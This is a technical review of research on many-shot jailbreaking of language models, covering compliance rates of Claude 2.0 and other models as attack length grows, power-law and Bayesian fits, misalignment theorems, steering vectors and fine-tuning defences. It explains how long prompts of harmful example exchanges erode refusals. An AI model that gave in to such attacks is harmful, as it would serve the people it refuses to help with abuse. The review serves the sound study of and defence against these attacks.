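The researchers used three sets of questions. The first contained requests for help with things that developers' usage policies forbid, such as disinformation. The second contained yes-or-no questions from a test of traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third contained innocent questions, for which the researchers counted how often the model replied with an insult.

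Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. On the psychopathy questions, Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and about 128 shots were enough to make every model adopt the harmful answers. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 complied with the forbidden requests, as judged by a classifier that was about 98% accurate on hand-labelled examples.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
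|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Some members of the team repeated the test with separate code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The most effective earlier method tested on that model had reached 2%.

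The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. The model still refused deceptive requests when all the examples were discriminatory, but when the examples came from every category except deception, it complied about as often as when they were all deceptive. This is what one would expect if the model infers a character from the examples. A series of bigoted answers fits a bigot as well as it fits someone who will help with anything, while a varied series mainly fits the latter. However, an informal account of characters, without any mathematics, predicts the same result.

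### The fitted curve

Counting replies reveals little when nearly all of them are refusals. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the model's surprise at a given harmful reply. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

average surprise after n shots = C × n^(−α) + K

K is the floor that the surprise approaches as n grows. C is the curve's height above that floor at one shot, and the exponent α determines how quickly the height shrinks. Halving the height takes twice as many shots if α is 1 and four times as many if α is 0.5. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with slope −α and an intercept set by C.

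The same power-law form fitted the results when Anil and colleagues gave the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0 six sets of ordinary questions, including trivia, logic and common-sense reasoning. They take this as some evidence that the jailbreak depends on the same mechanisms as in-context learning generally. If so, it would be difficult to remove the vulnerability without harming the model's useful ability to learn in context.

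Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer shots and had larger exponents. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, one formula with the same exponent fitted every size on a test of truthfulness and a set of arithmetic problems, and size affected only the floor. That formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size on the exponent may depend on the task.

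The formula for the older models also used (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) in place of n^(−α). This term stays nearly flat until n approaches n_c and then falls like an ordinary power law. Anil and colleagues call this a bounded power law. It fitted better with few shots, though they acknowledge that the extra parameter might be the reason.

They plot their curves without listing the exponents, but the table of compliance rates allows a rough estimate. The negative logarithm of a compliance rate is the surprise at compliance itself, whatever the wording. A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes to the rates from 32 to 205 shots gives these exponents, assuming a floor of zero:

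| Category | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0.67 |
| Deceptive | 0.85 |
| Discriminatory | 1.05 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.68 |

Each estimate uses only four points and depends heavily on the floor. If compliance with violent requests could never exceed about 61%, the floor would be 0.5 nats and the first exponent would be 0.98 instead of 0.67.

The exponent also depends on the type of response measured. For complete replies to forbidden requests, the plotted surprise stays roughly between 400 and 560 nats over the first 64 shots, so the exponent could hardly exceed 0.1 if the power law has a floor of zero. Most of that surprise comes from the choice of words, because even a model that was certain to comply couldn't predict a long reply word for word. Yes-or-no questions largely avoid this problem. The plot of psychopathy answers covers about five powers of ten in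 surprise but only about two in shots, which suggests that some of those exponents are well above one.

### Intercept and exponent

An attacker needs (C/s)^(1/α) shots to bring the excess surprise down to a level s. Doubling C doubles that number if α is 1 and quadruples it if α is 0.5, but the number stays finite. A defence that raises only the intercept therefore makes an attack longer, which may be enough if the model can't accept such a long prompt. Reducing the exponent α to zero would make additional shots useless.

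Anil and colleagues found that ordinary post-training raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. This was true of both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Changing the labels that marked the speakers also moved only the intercept.

The researchers then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten shots paired with harmless replies, and tested them on prompts with up to thirty shots. The intercept rose again, and the exponent for harmful replies hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten shots had the same result. These curves describe complete replies over a short range of shots, so the improbability of the exact wording might have hidden a change in the model's probability of complying.

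Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, came to the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended with a proper reply. In half of the attacks, the invented exchanges used made-up speaker labels instead of the model's own. On four test sets with up to 48 shots, the fine-tuning flattened the slope substantially and often removed it. In the insult test, it raised the share of appropriate replies at 48 shots from 3–4% to 97–100%. The model could still learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

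Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the varied labels, without which the training did not generalize beyond the training set. Their model was small and accepted only 8,192 tokens, so it isn't known whether the slope would have stayed flat over hundreds of shots. The language models used as judges also preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning can change the exponent.

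In Bayesian terms, a lower prior for a compliant Assistant only delays the effect of the examples. A flat slope means that the examples no longer work as evidence. The training could have flattened the slope by adding a new hypothesis, a speaker who refuses even after a long record of compliance. The invented exchanges are equally probable under this speaker and a compliant one, so they cannot favour either, and the relative probability of the two depends only on the prior.

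Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested more recent models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 10% of HarmBench requests after 32 shots, compared with 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% after 256 shots. The paper is inconsistent about how many shots produced some of the smaller models' figures, but the newer commercial models were evidently more resistant, though not immune. The same models were much weaker against attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. GPT-4o complied with every request in a second benchmark under one such attack.

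### Well-behaved and ill-behaved components

A theorem published before these measurements had already connected long prompts with mixtures of characters. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, divide a model's distribution over text into two parts:

P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a superposition of personas, citing Andreas and Nardo as inspirations. P₋ is an ill-behaved component with weight w, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 to +1, and the average score of P₋ is at most a negative number γ.

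The main assumption is that the components remain distinguishable, meaning that a new sentence drawn from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is. Then, for any w above zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score as close to γ as one likes. The proof constructs this prompt from sentences typical of P₋. Each adds more than β to the log odds on average, so about ln(1/w) / β sentences are enough to make the components equally probable. The arithmetic is the same as in the hostile persona example.

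Under the further assumption that the evidence from each sentence varies only by a limited amount, Wolf and colleagues prove that a protective text at the start of the prompt offers only finite protection. They also prove that a user can misalign a model over several turns of conversation. In experiments with the LLaMA models, a prompt of negative sentences made the model's distribution converge towards that of a negative component, and they used the speed of convergence to estimate how long a misaligning prompt would have to be. They also saw preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the ill-behaved component easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to misalign the model.

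The theorem's substance is in its assumption that evidence never runs out, rather than in the decomposition. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning may have made that assumption false for their attacks, if it taught the model that a good answer can follow a series of bad ones. The theorem also concerns whether a long enough prompt exists, and doesn't imply that surprise falls as a power law.

### Which prior gives a power law

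The following calculation is original to this reference; Anil and colleagues do not derive their curve from a prior over personas. The calculation assumes that each persona complies with any harmful request with a fixed probability p, that the answers are independent given the persona, and that all n examples in the prompt are compliant.

With two fixed personas, surprise eventually declines exponentially toward a floor instead of following a power law. In the example with the hostile and the helpful persona, the floor for another cynical answer is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. The surprise is 0.011 nats above the floor after ten answers and only about 0.0000002 nats above it after twenty. A power law with an exponent of one would have halved the excess between the tenth and twentieth answers. Any finite number of fixed personas eventually produces the same exponential decline, because the weight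 of every persona except the most compliant shrinks by a constant factor with each shot.

A smooth range of personas behaves differently. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a probability. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers. Each compliant answer multiplies the density by p, so after n of them the posterior is again a Beta distribution, with a + n in place of a. The probability that the next answer is compliant is the mean of this distribution:

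P(next answer complies) = (a + n) / (a + b + n)

The surprise at compliance is therefore

ln(1 + b / (a + n)) ≈ b / (a + n) ≈ b / n for large n

The exponent is exactly one. If all compliance rates are equally common, a and b are both 1, and the surprise falls from 0.087 nats after ten shots to 0.047 after twenty and 0.0099 after a hundred. The middle expression is also a bounded power law of the type that Anil and colleagues fitted, with α = 1 and n_c = a.

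The expected refusal rate falls slowly because there is always a more compliant persona that fits the evidence. After a hundred compliant answers, a persona that refuses one request in ten is no longer plausible, but one that refuses one in a hundred still is. Let q = 1 − p be a persona's refusal rate. If the prior density near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b−1), the posterior mean of q after n compliant answers is about b/n for large n, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

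This may explain the effect of post-training. If training makes personas rarer the closer they are to full compliance, it increases b, which raises the intercept and leaves the exponent at one. If training instead multiplied the weights of all highly compliant personas by the same small factor, it would delay the fall in surprise but leave the later part of the curve unchanged, because the factor cancels out among those personas. Both changes could be informally described as making bad characters less likely.

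Getting a different exponent requires a different prior. Suppose the prior puts a fraction of its weight exactly on a persona that always complies and spreads the rest smoothly. The smooth part's weight then falls as 1/n^b and the refusal rate within it falls as 1/n, so the overall surprise falls as 1/n^(1+b). If the persona that always complies has 1% of the weight and the rest is spread evenly, the exponent is close to one for the first few dozen shots. The curve bends at around a hundred shots, and the exponent then approaches two.

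For an exponent below one, the prior density must fall faster than any power of the refusal rate q as q approaches zero. One example is a density proportional to exp(−A/q), which is tiny for a persona that almost never refuses. Each additional shot shifts the posterior toward lower refusal rates, but the prior penalises each further reduction more heavily. After n shots, the two effects balance at q = √(A/n), which gives an exponent of one half.

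| Prior near full compliance | Surprise after many shots | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of fixed personas | exponential fall to a floor | none |
| Density proportional to q^(b−1) | b/n | 1 |
| The same, plus a persona that always complies | proportional to 1/n^(1+b) | 1 + b |
| Density proportional to exp(−A/q^s), with s > 0 | proportional to 1/n^(1/(1+s)) | 1/(1+s), below 1 |

Discounting the evidence also lowers the exponent. If n examples count as only √n independent ones, a smooth prior gives an exponent of one half.

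### Comparison with the measurements

The estimated exponents for forbidden requests, from 0.67 to 1.05, are close enough to one that a smooth prior with a modest floor could explain them. The steeper curves for yes-or-no questions would require a prior that concentrates weight at or near full compliance. The same prior does not have to fit both, since a persona may be more willing to admit to a trait than to help with a crime.

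The middle of the curve is a stricter test of the Beta prior. Under this prior, the compliance rate rises more slowly as the number of shots grows, so doubling the shots can at most double the rate. This remains true after averaging over requests with different values of a and b, or counting each shot as several observations. On Claude 2.0, going from 32 to 64 shots raised compliance with discriminatory requests from 8.2% to 33.2%, a factor of four. Compliance with violent requests and requests about illegal goods also more than doubled. So a Beta prior fails here, though it predicts roughly the right exponent. The steep rise looks more like a shift between two separate groups of personas, and the slower rise afterwards looks more like a shift along a continuous range of personas within the compliant group.

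Refusals in the prompt provide another check on the Beta model. Anil and colleagues put twenty refused requests before a 205-shot attack, and its success rate fell from 61% to 54%. If a is small, a 61% success rate after 205 shots implies that b is about 131. Twenty refusals raise b to 151 and lower the predicted rate to 58%, not far from the observed 54%.

The same arithmetic predicts poorly when the refusal comes at the end. Chen and colleagues added a single refused request to attacks on Llama 3.1 8B that had succeeded 63.5% of the time with 32 shots. A Beta model predicts about 62%, wherever the refusal goes. The measured rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final request. If the evidence is about a fixed persona, its order should not matter. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since a refusal placed last replaces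 the final request as the text directly before the model's reply.

### Explanations without personas

Anil and colleagues offer an explanation of the power law using a simplified model of a transformer. The model has a single attention head, which gathers information from earlier tokens. The head reads one vector from each shot and passes their average to the rest of the network. The average of n random vectors differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. To first order, these deviations cancel on average, so the expected probability of compliance differs from its limit by a term proportional to 1/n. The head also attends to the marker at the start of the text, and further shots gradually dilute this attention, which contributes another term proportional to 1/n.

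In the April 2024 preprint, the attention model had an exponent of one for identical shots but one half for varied shots, because the derivation bounded the size of a typical deviation. The conference version averages over random prompts instead and gets an exponent of one in both cases. The attention model and the smooth prior therefore give the same exponent for different reasons, so measuring an exponent of one cannot distinguish between them. Both need further assumptions to explain why larger Claude models had larger exponents.

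Chen and colleagues propose that the examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. In two small models, as the number of shots rose from one to sixteen, the internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They derive the direction of this movement from an approximation to gradient descent. But their formula for the displacement averages over the examples, so the expected displacement grows with the number of shots only if the step size does. The formula therefore doesn't explain why more shots have more effect. One would also expect steady movement if the model were accumulating log odds.

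Averaging over requests could produce a power law even if no individual request followed one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied this for repeated attempts at the same problem or jailbreak in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But the average failure rate over many problems often follows a power law in k. They proved that the power law has exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The average then depends on a few very hard problems. For Llama 3 8B, the jailbreaking prompts included no such group, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

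The integral is the same as in the smooth-prior calculation, but here it averages over separate problems rather than over personas within one prediction. Many-shot curves are also averages over requests. A model could have only two personas for each request and switch between them exponentially fast, at a rate that varied by request. If it switched slowly on enough requests, the average surprise would still fall as a power law, but the exponent would reflect the mix of requests rather than the prior over personas.

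*Escaping Alignment* (2026) found a way to recognize such an average. In repeated jailbreak attempts, the failure rate followed a power law only until the hardest prompt in the set dominated the average, and then it fell exponentially. With more prompts in the set, the exponential decline began after more attempts. Plotting the many-shot curve for each request separately would be a more direct test. With two personas, each curve should approach its floor exponentially, whereas a smooth prior would give each request its own power law.

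## A learning curve derived from Bayes' rule

Anil and colleagues used a power law because it fitted their measurements. In *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) instead derived a learning curve from the assumption that a model learns from examples by Bayes' rule. They fitted the curve to small synthetic networks and to real language models. Each parameter in their formula has a meaning, such as the prior probability of a behaviour, so fitting it before and after post-training should show what the training changed. They concluded that instruction tuning makes harmful behaviour less probable at the outset but doesn't remove the model's ability to pick it up again from a prompt.

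### From prior to curve

Arora and colleagues assume a fixed set of tasks, each with its own probability distribution over possible examples. A persona can be one of these tasks. The predictor averages over the tasks as it averages over sources in the theory of Xie and colleagues. Here, though, each example is a single symbol, so there are no misleading junctions between examples.

With two distributions, the derivation takes only a few lines. Let the target be the distribution that the examples illustrate, such as a psychopathic persona, and let the alternative be the model's usual behaviour. The target has prior probability ρ. The response shown in the examples has probability P₊ under the target and P₋ under the alternative. (The plus sign marks the target even when the target is the harmful persona.) After n examples, the weights of the two distributions are proportional to

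target: ρ × P₊^n

alternative: (1 − ρ) × P₋^n

Averaging P₊ and P₋ by these weights gives the probability of another such response:

P(next response) = [ρ P₊^(n+1) + (1 − ρ) P₋^(n+1)] / [ρ P₊^n + (1 − ρ) P₋^n]

An example in a real prompt has many tokens and may be more or less informative. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with Kn, where K is an efficiency coefficient that they fit to the data. If K is 0.5, two examples count as one. (This K is unrelated to the floor of the power law, which has the same letter.)

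The table shows the curve for P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.1, a prior of 0.001 and K = 1.

| Shots | Posterior probability of the target | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.89 |

If the prior is small, the curve starts near P₋ and rises toward P₊. Each shot adds K × ln(P₊/P₋) to the log odds of the target, or 2.2 in this example, which determines how steeply the curve rises. The prior determines when it rises. Dividing the prior odds by nine delays the whole curve by exactly one shot. Lowering the prior from one in a thousand to one in a billion delays it by about six shots, or by about 126 if K is 0.05.

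Under this law, the claim that post-training changes only the prior implies that the curve moves to the right but keeps its steepness and ceiling.

### Identical examples and tied parameters

Arora and colleagues state their theorem for examples drawn at random from any distribution, but the proof in their appendix covers only a distribution that always produces the same symbol, so every example in the prompt is identical. For varied examples, the formula is an approximation that uses average probabilities in place of P₊ and P₋.

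The approximation can be rough. Suppose that one persona answers "yes" 90% of the time and another answers "yes" 10% of the time. The prompt contains random answers from the first persona, which has a prior of 0.001. An exact calculation gives the next answer an average probability of 0.56 after four examples and 0.78 after eight, while the formula gives 0.37 and 0.82. The exact curve rises more gradually because it averages over prompts, and those that happen to contain more typical answers shift the posterior toward the first persona after fewer examples. No value of K makes the formula match both exact values, since K only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally.

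This matters more for GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues, where examples from one source differ from each other, than for tests of personality traits, where every example shows the trait and so counts as the same observation.

Another simplification reduces the number of parameters. With M tasks, the general formula needs the probability of each task's examples under every task, which makes M² probabilities, plus M priors and K. For the five sources in GINC, that is 31 numbers, and only five of the probabilities are directly visible in the data, as the ceilings that the curves approach. Arora and colleagues therefore tie parameters together. In their main version, all the wrong tasks give the same probability to examples from a particular task, which leaves 3M + 1 parameters, or 16 for GINC. The law then reduces to the two-distribution formula above, with a single alternative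 standing for all the other tasks.

Tying makes the law easier to fit but removes differences among the rival personas. A series of bigoted answers is more likely under a persona that helps with anything than under a polite persona, and the tied law can't represent this. It also can't represent a steep rise followed by a slow one, which is how Claude 2.0's compliance with several types of harmful request grew.

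The law also gives every example the same weight, however many came before it. Later models let evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. They include those in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how language models learn a graph's structure from a prompt.

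### Fits to synthetic networks

Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with one to sixteen layers on GINC. Those with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The researchers then fitted the Bayesian law, the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic law to the learning curves. They added the logistic law, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the number of shots, because it levels off at both ends, as the bounded power law does.

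Error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the average actual probability, so an error of 0.05 means a typical miss is 5% of the average. Each law in the table was fitted to the first part of the curve and tested on the rest, except in the last row, where it was fitted and tested on the same data. The figures are averages over networks of five different depths, and the Bayesian law is the tied version.

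| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| All | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The Bayesian law extrapolates best from the first 5% of the points. It also did so for a separate group of networks that had all trained for the same number of steps, with an error of 0.047 compared with 0.073 for the power law. From the first 10%, however, the power law extrapolates slightly better, and with more data all four laws do almost equally well. When fitted to the whole curve, the Bayesian law is slightly worse than the others.

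The tied Bayesian law's advantage with few data may have more to do with its tied parameters than with Bayes' rule. The untied version also follows from Bayes' rule and fitted the whole curve almost as well as the logistic law did, but its error in extrapolating from the first 5% was 0.182, the highest of any law. The power law and the tied Bayesian law, which extrapolated best from the first 5%, have 15 and 16 parameters for GINC, while the bounded and logistic laws have 20.

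GINC's five sources are equally common, so the fitted priors should be equal if they represent what the model says they do. They were noisy but roughly equal, and closer to equal when the examples were longer. K also increased with example length, as expected if longer examples carry more information, and was generally higher in deeper networks.

### Fits to real models

The real-world tests covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues used two reasoning tests, three sets of yes-or-no questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and many-shot jailbreaks based on HarmBench. For each model and test, they built 50 prompts, each with as many examples as the model could accept. They discarded the last tenth of each prompt because many models perform worse near the end of their context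 window.

The average errors were 0.163 for the tied Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law, 0.160 for the logistic law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

HarmBench accounts for nearly two-thirds of the Bayesian law's total error, although it is one of six tests. The law's error was between 0.01 and 0.11 on the personality questions. On HarmBench, it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical miss was larger than the average probability. The Bayesian law's small lead over the power law depends on one fit, Gemma 7B on HarmBench. Without that fit, both laws have an average error of 0.156, and the bounded and logistic laws are slightly better at 0.153.

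All these figures come from fitting a law to an entire curve. A good fit doesn't establish that the law could have predicted the rest of the curve from the first few shots, particularly on HarmBench, where even the complete fits were poor. Arora and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian law could predict safety failures in long conversations from a few early turns, and they write in their abstract that it accurately predicts when suppressed behaviour will return. But all their extrapolation results, including those in the appendices, are from GINC.

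Arora and colleagues also use the fits to argue against the simplified attention model that Anil and colleagues proposed to explain the power law. That model's curve levels off only after many shots, whereas the laws that level off at both ends fitted real models better. This is a reasonable objection to the attention model as a complete account, but the difference in average error is small.

Arora and colleagues describe their law as competitive with formulas that have no theoretical basis. They say their results strengthen the claim that language models perform Bayesian inference, without necessarily proving it. If a logistic curve with no prior fits equally well, the quality of the fit can't show whether the models perform Bayesian inference.

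The comparison also doesn't distinguish Bayesian learners from other kinds. A predictor with the Beta prior discussed earlier is fully Bayesian, yet its curve is approximately a bounded power law, one of the supposedly non-Bayesian alternatives. The fits compare the curve for one kind of prior, a small set of fixed distributions, with curves of other shapes.

### What post-training changes

Researchers disagree about whether post-training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing behaviour more probable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, and argues that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can either elicit existing behaviour or create new capabilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the answer may depend on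 what the model could do before post-training. Under the hypothesis that only the prior changes, post-training is a strict form of elicitation that reweights whole distributions without changing the behaviour within each one. The Bayesian law makes this hypothesis testable, because P₊ and K should stay the same if it is true.

Arora and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on GINC. They fine-tuned each network on sequences from one of the five sources, using 1% to 100% as many examples as in pretraining. Small amounts of fine-tuning moved the fitted prior abruptly towards that source but had little effect on the ceilings for the other four, so examples in the prompt could still bring those sources back. This agrees with the hypothesis. With more fine-tuning, the other four ceilings also fell, so the training had changed more than just the prior.

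In these experiments, larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their ceilings fell, which suggested that fine-tuning becomes more superficial as models grow. Most of the difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues gave every size the same amount of computation. In the first comparison, all the networks had trained for the same number of steps, which left the small ones undertrained.

They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The preferred sequences came from one source and the rejected ones from the other four. DPO needed very little data to suppress those four so thoroughly that examples in the prompt couldn't restore them. Under the Bayesian law, a lower prior alone could only increase the number of examples needed to restore them.

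More DPO also reduced the probability of the preferred source. This can happen because DPO rewards the gap between the two responses, which can widen while both become less probable. Eventually the learning curve collapsed. Increasing DPO from 50 examples to 5,000 raised the Bayesian law's average error from 0.054 to 0.119, and the other laws did about as badly. Supervised fine-tuning raised the error similarly, from 0.034 to 0.111. The fitted parameters are therefore least reliable after heavy training, when they would be most useful for understanding what has changed.

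### Llama before and after instruction tuning

The last experiment compared the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B Base with its post-trained version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Instruct started with lower fitted probabilities for the harmful behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior approached its maximum in both models. Arora and colleagues took this as further evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggest this may be because developers still use much less computation for instruction tuning than for pretraining.

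The fitted values of P₊ and K don't support such a strong conclusion. For the three personality tests, the table gives a range for P₊ because the researchers jointly fitted answers with and without the trait.

| Test | P₊, Base | P₊, Instruct | K, Base | K, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
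| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| CREAK (common-sense claims, true or false) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.399 | 0.222 |
| LogiQA (multiple-choice reasoning) | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.033 | 1.539 |

Instruction tuning changed more than the prior, because a change in the prior alone would have left P₊ and K the same on each test. The ceiling on the personality tests rose from barely above 50% to nearly 100%. With enough examples, the instruction-tuned model was much better at consistently answering as a psychopath, or as someone who isn't one. On HarmBench, the ceiling fell by more than half.

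These differences may have other causes. The Base model's performance deteriorated in prompts with many shots, which may have lowered its ceilings. The HarmBench score measures compliance only indirectly. Arora and colleagues had an uncensored model write the harmful answers, forced each one to begin with "Here is how", and measured only the probability of that opening. Instruction tuning could have made the phrase less likely without making the model equally less willing to help. The values of K are even harder to interpret, because the evidence from each shot also depends on P₋. On LogiQA, K increased 46-fold, but the Base model was close to guessing among four options, and a nearly flat curve contains little information about how fast it rises. It is also unclear whether the data can determine the fitted priors.

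The rise of the posterior towards its maximum is also weaker evidence than it seems. When fitting the tied law, Arora and colleagues required examples to be more probable under their own distribution than under the alternative (P₊ above P₋). With this constraint and a positive K, the posterior always approaches one as examples accumulate, whatever the prior. The fit can therefore show how many examples this takes, but not whether it would happen. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about misaligning prompts has a similar limitation. They also report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning makes the ill-behaved component easier to distinguish, which would also count against the explanation that only the prior changes.

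The results do support the weaker claim that ordinary instruction tuning left Llama 3.1 8B able to adopt harmful answers to personality questions when the prompt contained enough examples of such answers. This is important for safety, but the tuning may still have considerably changed how the model learns from examples and how consistently it then keeps to the persona.

Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning against many-shot attacks flattened the learning curve of this same Instruct model. This does not necessarily contradict the stronger claim, because under the two-distribution law a very low prior also makes the curve flat at first. With P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.1, K = 0.05 and a prior of one in a million, the probability of the response stays at about 0.10 for all 48 shots of their longest test. The two distributions become equally probable only after about 126 shots. Ackerman and Panickssery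 estimated that, on one of their four test sets, attacks on the fine-tuned model would begin to succeed at around 256 shots. A prompt of that length would need about 32,000 tokens, four times what they could fit in the model's context window.

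## Predicting the point at which a model changes character

Researchers can also change a model's character by adding a steering vector to its activations instead of adding examples to the prompt. In a paper published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, Bigelow and colleagues proposed one formula for both methods. The formula uses the number of examples and the strength of the steering to predict how likely the model is to answer as a certain persona. It also predicts how many examples are needed to make that persona the more likely one.

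### The belief dynamics equation

The formula compares two hypotheses. One is a target persona, such as a psychopath, and the other is its complement, which stands for every other way of answering. The log odds of the target are

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples showing the target persona and m is the strength of the steering. The other four letters are parameters that the researchers fit to data. The logistic function converts log odds into a probability:

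P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

This function is S-shaped. The model assumes that the target persona always gives the answer typical of it and that the complement never does. P(target) is therefore also the probability of a typical answer. (One intermediate equation in the paper has signs that conflict with this. The version here follows the paper's definition of the log odds and its final model.)

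The constant b is the prior log odds. Without examples or steering, the other terms are zero, so an experimenter can calculate b directly from the model's answers to single questions. If the model gives the psychopathic answer 1.8% of the time, b is −4. This calculation assumes that the model's usual persona never gives that answer, so it counts any callous answers from an otherwise ordinary character as a small probability of a psychopath. The law of Arora and colleagues allows the usual persona to give that answer now and then, so an experimenter cannot calculate the prior from the starting rate alone.

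The term a m represents steering. To make a steering vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's activations over questions answered as the persona would answer them, then subtracted the average over questions answered the opposite way. They multiplied this vector by m and added it to the activations in one layer. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

To see why this should change the log odds by a m, suppose that they are a linear function of the activations v:

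log odds = w · v + constant

Adding m times the steering vector d then changes the log odds by m (w · d), which is the same for every v, and so for every prompt. In Bayes' rule, the part of the log odds that does not depend on the text is the prior, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior. The argument depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. If a network encoded a persona along a curve, the same vector would have different effects on different prompts.

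The last term, γ N^(1−α), is the evidence from the examples. If α were zero, each example would add γ to the log odds, as in the simple calculation with the hostile persona. When α is positive, each new example adds less than the one before. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, four examples contribute 2, sixteen contribute 4 and a hundred contribute 10. The first example adds 1 and the hundredth adds 0.05.

### The crossover point

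The target persona becomes the more probable one when the log odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies only if a m + b is negative. Otherwise the target persona is at least as probable as its complement before the model has any examples.

With b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 1, the crossover without steering comes at 4² = 16 examples. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 brings it forward to 3² = 9, and steering away with m = −1 delays it to 5² = 25. If b is −8 instead, the crossover without steering comes at 8² = 64. The table gives the probability of the target persona in each case.

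| Examples | b = −4, no steering | b = −4, m = 1 | b = −4, m = −1 | b = −8, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 27% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 50% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% | 95% | 50% |

Steering affects the probability most near the crossover. Changing m from −1 to 1 raises it by 4 percentage points with no examples and by 46 points with 16. A developer who tested a steered model only with short prompts could easily conclude that the steering did very little.

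Because of the discount, lowering the prior also delays the change by more examples when the persona is already improbable. Halving the prior odds subtracts 0.69 from b, which moves the crossover from 16 examples to 22 if b was −4, and from 64 to about 76 if b was −8. Under the law of Arora and colleagues, which weights all examples equally, halving the odds would delay the change equally in both cases.

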